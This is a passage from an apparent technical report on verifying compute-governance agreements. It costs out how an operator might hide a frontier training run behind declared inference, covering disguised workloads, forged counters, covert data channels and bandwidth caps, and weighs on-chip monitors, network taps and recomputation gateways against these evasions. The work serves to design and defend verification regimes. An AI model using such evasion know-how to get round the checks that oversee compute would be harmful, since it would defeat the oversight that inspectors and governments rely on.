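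Rahman and Tajdari call such slowdowns unviable for frontier training, but they did not measure them. The slowdowns are far below the factor of 100 that Scher and Thiergart aimed for with their bandwidth cap, and could effectively be even smaller if the operator uses inference it wanted to run anyway as cover. Since the disguises don't slow training enough to deter operators, monitoring the chip would have to deter them through the risk of being caught.

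### A classifier that both sides know

The operator's chance of being caught depends partly on what it knows about the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with access to the classifier a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the program.

In an agreement between rival governments, the operator would normally know the classifier without having to steal it. A state is unlikely to allow a secret program to monitor its AI chips, and both sides would want to check that the other had not tampered with the program. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say that monitoring devices for such agreements must be fully open source and auditable so that all parties can trust them.

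The 43% detection rate may be too optimistic for that case, because the researchers had retrained the classifier since the evader last studied it. The version the evader had studied detected the best disguise only 6% of the time. In an hour of 30-second windows, a chip with an honest operator sets off about 4 false alarms. A 43% detection rate would produce about 52 alarms in that hour and stand out clearly, but a 6% rate would produce only 7.

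Keeping the timing of checks secret would help against an operator who trains only between checks, but not against a disguise that works all the time, because the operator can test the disguise in advance on its own copy of the classifier.

Inspectors could also store the readings and re-examine them with later versions of the classifier, which might catch a disguise that earlier versions missed. The operator would have to consider whether its disguise could withstand every future classifier. The experiment suggests that the disguise would fail once inspectors had examples of it to train a classifier on, but they would first have to discover the disguise or invent it themselves.

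### Forged readings

All these results assume that the readings are real. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, but an operator under inspection could forge or replay the readings, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, just as it could with byte counts from the network card.

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a monitoring system would need to prevent this:

- The monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator's software can't alter.
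- The chip must sign each report with a key built into the hardware. The report must also include a fresh random number from the inspector, so that the operator can't reuse an old one.
- The hardware must check the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator can't install a version that labels everything as inference.

Today's chips have some of the parts such a monitor would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware at startup and can produce signed reports about its configuration, but concludes that using such features for governance still requires research and development. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks encrypt all the connections among their 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. The encryption protects data in transit but doesn't stop an operator from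 misreporting the counters.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They say anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. Researchers have broken NVIDIA's protections at low cost, and the company doesn't claim these protections withstand advanced physical attacks.

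Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring power from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used this method to flag at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training.

### Secure hardware beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip and signs statements about its work. It could certify, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

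Besides performance counters, the guarantee processor could read the chip's memory, incoming instructions, power use and network traffic. Petrie and Aarne favor comparing several sources, because an operator would then have to falsify all of them.

Their most robust design, which they call an interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The processor then acts as a network tap inside the enclosure, where the operator can't bypass it with another cable. It also controls the encryption keys, so it can identify which chips are exchanging data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's. A redesigned network card could serve as the interlock on existing machines, but NVLink traffic wouldn't pass through it, so the enclosure would have to hold all the GPUs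 that NVLink connects.

They compare four places where the monitoring could run:

| Location | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected software on the server's CPU | Fastest to deploy | Vulnerable to skilled physical attacks, and the operator can run other software instead |
| New firmware on processors already in the AI hardware | Fast, if the manufacturer helps | Difficult for outsiders to audit |
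| A separate device added to existing machines | Needs no new AI chip | Easier to disconnect from the chip |
| A processor built into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Can't be added to chips already in use |

The last estimate is 1 to 4 years to change the designs of the leading chips and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier work. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data center construction. A prototype that monitors power use already existed. But in 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* reported that full governance features built into the chip were still unavailable for most hardware.

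The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. It must release up to 1,200 watts of heat from a chip like NVIDIA's B200 without leaving an opening for tools. Larger enclosures that hold many GPUs are easier to design, but parts inside them fail more often, and an attacker who opens one can reach all its chips. Petrie and Aarne found no public reports of anyone breaking the best commercial enclosures for security chips, but they think states probably could. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state attackers as an open problem.

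An agreement could tolerate some weakness in the enclosures. If the agreement only has to detect violations, an enclosure needs to show that someone has opened it but doesn't have to disable the chip. A state might manage to open a few enclosures without leaving a trace, but it would have to open thousands for a large training run. Cameras and surprise inspections would make that harder.

Cankaya argues against relying on trusted chips at all, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden changes. He also doubts that seals and enclosures will fully protect against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. His system would rely on taps, guards and cameras, and use seals and signing keys only as additional layers.

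He also objects that even accurate readings, such as traffic totals, would not reveal which model is serving users or what they use it for.

Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They say that on-chip features could offer the most complete view of what the chips do, but that these features have severe security problems and states may have to replace insecure chips. Their plan makes these features only one of six layers.

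### Measurements that assume dishonest firmware

Monfared and colleagues looked for measurements that could work even if the operator controlled both the server and the GPU's firmware. In their method, an inspector's computer sends the GPU a puzzle that includes a fresh random number, then checks the answer and how long it took. If another program is using the same parts of the chip, the answer takes longer. They tested three puzzles. The first requires many parallel guesses, the second requires a long chain of calculations that can't be done in parallel, and the third requires multiplying large matrices, which is also the main work of running AI models. In each case, running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally delayed them more.

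These puzzles show that a chip is busy but not whether it is training or serving. They also slow down honest work and use extra power, because the chip has to solve them continuously.

The fourth test examines memory. The inspector first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, then sends a challenge at an unpredictable moment. The GPU must compute a hash that requires reading the data in a random order. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's. This resembles Cankaya's memory challenge, but it times a computation over the whole block rather than individual reads, so the delay is much easier to measure.

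The memory test could help distinguish training from serving, because training needs more memory. Suppose an 80-gigabyte H100 serves a model with 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The chip can hold both the weights and a 60-gigabyte block. Training the same model takes about 64 gigabytes, so the operator would have to move most of the block off the chip and would fail the next challenge.

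In the same example, an honest operator would have only 4 gigabytes left for the KV cache, which would limit how many users the GPU could serve at once. The test uses little power and barely slows the chip, but an agreement would have to require operators to reserve much of the memory for it.

The experiment also compared the GPU's memory only with the server's. NVLink is about seven times as fast as PCIe on an H100, so data in a neighboring GPU's memory would cause a much shorter delay than data in the server's memory. Inspectors would probably have to challenge every GPU in an NVLink group at the same time, so that none had room to hold another's data. Monfared and colleagues have not set pass thresholds or measured the tests' error rates. They describe the tests as indicators of how someone is using a GPU and leave the design of a full monitoring system to future work.

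## One hidden training run costed at every vantage point

The experiments and designs at each vantage point involve different models, chips and cluster sizes, which makes their results hard to compare. To put them on one scale, suppose that an operator hides the same training run in the same cluster each time. The cluster has 25,600 GPUs in 100 of Cankaya's 256-GPU units, and the operator has declared that it only serves users. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

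- The GPUs are NVIDIA Hopper chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, eight to a server, and each has its own 400-gigabit link.
- A busy unit reads 442,000 tokens per second and writes 385,000, as in Cankaya's border estimate. It serves its users without exchanging tensors with other units.
- The hidden model has 671 billion weights. One copy in training takes up 5.4 terabytes, which fits easily in a unit's 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so each unit trains one copy.
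- A training step takes ten seconds, and a full update is 1.34 terabytes in each direction.
- Unobserved, the run would occupy all 25,600 GPUs for 90 days, or about 55 million GPU-hours.
- The copies keep computing while they exchange updates, and rarer or compressed updates don't harm the model. This favors the operator.
- The instruments work as intended and no hidden cable bypasses them, except where stated.

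Unless a source is named, the slowdown factors are this report's own calculations from these assumptions, not measurements. Only their orders of magnitude deserve much weight.

### At the border

If every unit is busy serving, the cluster sends out 100 × 0.77 = 77 Gb/s. An operator that trains on all its GPUs has to fake all of that traffic. Three ordinary servers could send it, at the 37 Gb/s per server that Cankaya and colleagues cite. None of the site's 3,200 GPU servers would have to wait, so the slowdown factor is about 1.

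Recomputation makes cover far more expensive, because the declared model has to produce the answers. If genuine serving needs a share *u* of the GPU time, the hidden run gets the rest:

slowdown factor = 1 ÷ (1 − *u*).

At *u* = 0.9 the slowdown factor is 10, and the 90-day run takes about two and a half years. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives the same limit, which is that hidden work has to fit into the machine time that declared work leaves free. Its formula also allows for number formats, since an A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. That doesn't change the slowdown factor if the operator would have trained with 8-bit numbers anyway.

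The factor falls quickly when the operator declares low utilization. At *u* = 0.6 it is 2.5, and at *u* = 0.4 it is 1.7, enough to lengthen the run from 90 days to 150. A factor of 100 would require *u* = 0.99. Because demand changes over the day, an honest operator may also have many idle chips. Inspectors therefore can't treat low utilization as a violation unless the agreement sets a minimum.

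The factor depends on the GPU time that the output really needs, which may be less than the operator declares. Suppose inspectors believe that a full unit produces 385,000 tokens per second, but the operator's software can produce twice as many. A unit that looks full is then half idle, and the factor is 2. If the software is only 10% faster than inspectors believe, an apparent *u* of 0.9 is really 0.82, and the factor drops from 10 to 5.5.

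Cankaya proposes "resource accounting" for this problem, in which inspectors would simulate how the declared work occupies the hardware and compare the result with the tokens produced. They would need to know the batch size, because a GPU produces more tokens per second when it handles more requests together. When Cankaya reran work on a different type of GPU, he could detect a changed compression format but not a changed batch size. An operator that understated its batches could therefore make its chips look busier than they were, unless inspectors reproduced the original rounding exactly.

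The formula also oversimplifies by treating a GPU as either busy or free. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes answers, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits unused. In Lucid Computing's example, a rack generating 100,000 tokens per second uses only about 11% of its peak arithmetic speed. If an operator could run a whole training job in those gaps, the factor would be close to 1 even at *u* = 0.9. BubbleTea, the system that fine-tunes a model in the gaps during serving, has been demonstrated on only four GPUs.

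### At each unit's uplink

Under a bandwidth cap, the slowdown depends on whether an update crosses the uplink before the GPUs have finished the steps that lead to the next one:

slowdown factor = time to send an update ÷ computing time between updates,

with a minimum of 1. Lucid Computing's cap of 14 Mb/s per GPU comes to about 444 megabytes per second for a 256-GPU unit. A full update then takes 50 minutes. If the copies synchronize at every step, the factor is about 300. It drops to 3 if they synchronize every 100 steps and to 1 if they do so every 500.

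Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 megabyte per second is just enough for the unit's serving traffic if every token is encoded in two bytes. Sending a full update under that cap would take more than 15 days. The factor is about 1,300 if the operator synchronizes every 100 steps and 270 if it synchronizes every 500. If the operator achieves the 10,000-fold reduction in traffic that Scher and Thiergart think is probably possible, the factor falls to 13.

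The operator could avoid the uplinks by training inside one unit. The cap would then not limit the run, and the slowdown factor would be 1 because the run would need no more GPU-hours than before. But a unit has only 256 GPUs, so the run would take almost 25 years.

### Inside the cluster

No defensible slowdown factor exists for switch records. Traffic between experts can hide the extra bytes, but the addresses would show units exchanging data without a declared reason. Even if the operator cut this exchange 10,000-fold, each unit would still send 13.4 megabytes per second to the others, and the switches would sample a few hundred of the packets an hour. To hide the exchange, the operator would have to falsify the records or declare a layout that explained it. Neither uses GPU time, so the run would continue at full speed until someone found out.

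Sampling fibers also creates a risk of detection instead of a slowdown. Suppose each unit has its own optical selector, which captures one random moment per second. If the units synchronize every 100 steps, all 100 of them send a burst lasting about a tenth of a second each time. Each selector has roughly a 10% chance of catching its unit's burst, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The first synchronization would probably expose the run less than 17 minutes after it started.

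The network-card thresholds from the MIRI experiment don't transfer to this cluster, because experts on different servers exchange too much data. If trusted cards instead counted only the traffic that leaves the unit, and each of the 32 servers were allowed 1 megabyte per second, the factor would be 42 with synchronization every 100 steps, but 1 after a 10,000-fold reduction. Honest answers in full wrappers would be about three times that allowance, so the limit behind these figures might not be workable.

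To disguise training from monitors on the chip, the operator must mix real computation into it. Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowdowns by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3, and the mixtures that Rahman and Tajdari tested imply 1.7 to 7.7. The 90-day run would therefore take between four months and almost two years, and the classifier may still recognize it as training.

A hidden training run is easier to recognize on a large cluster because inspectors could use the total number of alarms, even if they couldn't trust the verdict on any single chip. At the study's false-alarm rate, 25,600 GPUs with no hidden run would set off about 800 alarms every half minute. A hidden run on every chip would set off about 11,000, even if the classifier caught only 43% of the training windows, its rate against the hardest disguise. Inspectors would first have to learn the normal alarm rate for busy servers.

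From measurements on A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a power meter outside the chip can't by itself rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's rated capacity for the declared number format. The operator can hide the most work when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, because a busier machine provides more cover but leaves less free time. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions apply, the amount they can't rule out falls to 5.9%. Ordinary training reaches only about 40% of rated speed, so that limit would slow a hidden run by a factor of at least 7.

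| Vantage point | What it records | What cover must reproduce | Main cost to the operator | Who must be trusted | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border, metadata | Addresses, times, byte totals | 77 Gb/s of plausible traffic | Three ordinary servers, factor about 1 | Whoever runs the border tap | All internal traffic |
| Border, content with recomputation | Hashes of all messages | Genuine answers from the declared model | GPU time, factor 1 ÷ (1 − *u*) | No single processor, since each side checks the other's | Idle chips, and results that stay inside |
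| Unit uplink with a cap | Byte totals, which it also limits | Nothing, but hidden traffic must fit under the cap | Waiting, factor from 1 to over 1,000 | The shaper, or one from each side | Training inside a unit |
| Switch records | Which machines exchange data, when and how much | The declared pattern of traffic | False records or a false layout, no defensible factor | Whoever configures the switches, and their maker | Traffic that never reaches the switch |
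| Sampled fibers | Random pieces of tensors | Tensors from declared work | Risk of capture, no defensible factor | The recorder and the rerun clusters | Copper links, and training inside a unit |
| Network cards | Bytes per server | Totals below a threshold | Factor 1 if the operator controls the software, otherwise dependent on the limit | The card's controller and its maker | Links between GPUs in one server |
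| On-chip monitors | Activity, memory, power | The behavior of a chip that serves users | Mixed-in computation, factor about 1.4 to 7.7 | The chip's maker and its firmware | Which model is running, and unfamiliar disguises |

### Checking three meters against one another

Several meters can expose a lie that a single meter would miss, because bytes that leave one end of a cable have to arrive at the other. Suppose three meters count what one unit sends beyond its own servers: one on the unit's network cards, one on the switch that connects the unit to everything else, and one at the border. During a minute of honest serving, each reads 5.8 gigabytes.

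Suppose the unit also trains, synchronizing every 100 steps. It then sends an average of 80.5 gigabytes per minute to other units, while border traffic stays the same. The true readings are 86.3 gigabytes per minute at both the cards and the switch, and 5.8 at the border.

If the operator falsifies only the card reading, it differs from the switch reading by 80.5 gigabytes. If the operator falsifies both, all three meters read 5.8 gigabytes. The border meter is accurate but can't detect the gradients, because they never reach it. But if the inspector controls the switch, the operator can't hide the gap by changing the other two readings. One trustworthy meter is therefore enough, provided that the hidden traffic has to cross it.

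The same comparison also catches fake answers sent from the operator's three ordinary servers, because the border meter reads 5.8 gigabytes for the unit while the cards record none of it. The operator could make the totals match by sending the padding through the GPU servers instead, so consistency checks on byte counts make lying more complicated without slowing the hidden run much.

In practice, totals from different meters never match exactly. Some meters count packet headers and others don't, which makes a difference of about a fifth for a 250-byte packet. Switches also drop packets. A burst near the end of an interval may fall into different minutes on two clocks, so inspectors should compare running totals over hours. Missing meters cause more trouble. Konishi and colleagues tried to match a training job on the SAKURAONE cluster with switch counters, but the job ran in both of the cluster's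 blocks and they had readings from only one. For another job, the counters also included traffic from a six-server job in the same block.

The hidden run is therefore much easier to detect on a unit's uplink than inside the unit. If inspectors can explain traffic to within 1%, they could overlook 38 of the 3,800 gigabytes per second that the experts inside a unit may exchange, which is 28 times what the hidden run needs when it synchronizes every 100 steps. On the uplink, honest answers amount to 96 megabytes per second, so the same 1% is about 1 megabyte per second. Even if the hidden run's traffic were reduced 10,000-fold, the remaining 13.4 megabytes per second would stand out there.

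Comparing hashes is stricter than comparing byte totals, because padding can't make two different messages match. A commenter on Cankaya's working paper suggested applying this to training across several sites by requiring the hash of each message leaving one monitored data center to match the hash of a message entering another. Cankaya replied that capturing all of this traffic would be expensive and that inspectors could sample the fibers at random.

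A second instrument also helps inspectors work out what caused an alarm. Other commenters on the working paper worried that an operator could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. A technical fault in a recomputation might make it fail, but would not also send 80 extra gigabytes per minute between units.

### Which instruments make others unnecessary

A trusted gateway that hashes every message at the border can also count bytes, so separate flow records would add almost nothing. A trusted shaper on a unit's uplink likewise makes the network cards' totals for that boundary unnecessary. Trusted taps on every fiber between units would replace the spine switches' records for those fibers, because a tap can capture addresses as well as content. None of these instruments replaces leaf-switch records or on-chip monitors, which cover work inside the unit.

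Cankaya points out that perfect monitoring at the border would, in principle, make every internal tap unnecessary. But some internal taps would still be needed if the operator used its new model inside the building. A trusted monitor on every chip could make most network instruments unnecessary for detecting training, but inspectors would have to trust the most complex device in the building.

Costs to the operator don't always add up when inspectors combine instruments, because one expense can sometimes defeat two of them. At *u* = 0.9, each chip does nine times as much serving as training. That serving produces the genuine answers that pass recomputation, and it also dilutes the training on the chip. The operator pays for it once, so the factor remains 10. The risk of discovery does accumulate across layers of monitoring, as Rahman and Tajdari argue of evasion costs in general.

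Waiting can also overlap with computation. Suppose the border gateway holds the hidden run to a tenth of its normal speed and each uplink has the 444-megabyte cap. With synchronization every 100 steps, an update takes about an hour to send, while the GPUs need almost three hours to compute the next one. The two limits together therefore slow the run by a factor of 10, not 10 × 3.

### The pair that covers the most

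For an agreement that restricts training, the best pair of measures is probably a hashing gateway with recomputation, plus a strict cap on each unit's uplink. Recomputation limits the time GPUs can spend on a hidden run, and the cap makes it harder for units to work together. With the cap at 1 megabyte per second, genuine prompts at *u* = 0.9 use most of the incoming allowance. Even after a 10,000-fold reduction in its traffic, the hidden run slows by a factor of about 66, compared with 10 for recomputation alone and 13 for the cap alone. At *u* = 0.4, the pair still slows the run by a factor of about 21. With a looser cap of 444 megabytes per second, the operator can synchronize every 500 steps, and the factor at *u* = 0.4 is only 1.7.

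This pair needs relatively little access. All the serving traffic would fit on one 400-gigabit border link, and the 100 uplinks would need 100 shapers, or 200 if each side installs its own. The alternatives inside the cluster are 800 spine switches, 25,600 links between units, 25,600 network cards, or 25,600 GPUs. But inspectors would also need rerun clusters inside the building, and they would have to make sure that no cable between units bypassed the shapers.

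Inspectors could strengthen the pair by moving the gateway from the border to the uplinks. Cankaya says that for serving, the monitored unit can be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators. One unit's answers need less than 1 Gb/s, so an ordinary 10-gigabit network card could handle them. Gradients sent from one unit to another would then have to pass as answers from the declared model.

Two gaps would remain. If inspectors tolerate small mismatches in a rerun, the choice of tokens could carry about 4.8 kilobytes per second from each unit. If 10,000 random challenges all succeed, inspectors can be 95% confident only that at most 0.03% of the records are false, which leaves room for another 29 kilobytes per second. Even using both gaps, a run that needed 13.4 megabytes per second would slow by a factor of about 400. The gateway does little to limit what comes in, because prompts can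 contain almost anything, but each copy also has to send out its own update. Once inspectors trust the hashing at every uplink, the cap is mainly a backup.

Cankaya ranks the instruments differently and puts storage taps second, after the border, because the taps show which models the servers load. But a hidden training run might avoid the storage network.

Storage taps would still be a useful third instrument, because a run this long has to survive many breakdowns. Cankaya and colleagues use the rate of unexpected hardware failures from Meta's Llama 3 training, which was one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the cluster would have about 12 failures a day, or roughly one every eight days for each unit. A unit that lost its copy could fetch the 5.4 terabytes from another unit in under four hours at 444 megabytes per second. At 1 megabyte per second, this would take two months, so the operator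 would need checkpoints on the storage network, where taps would record them, or on drives in the servers, where inspectors could look for them.
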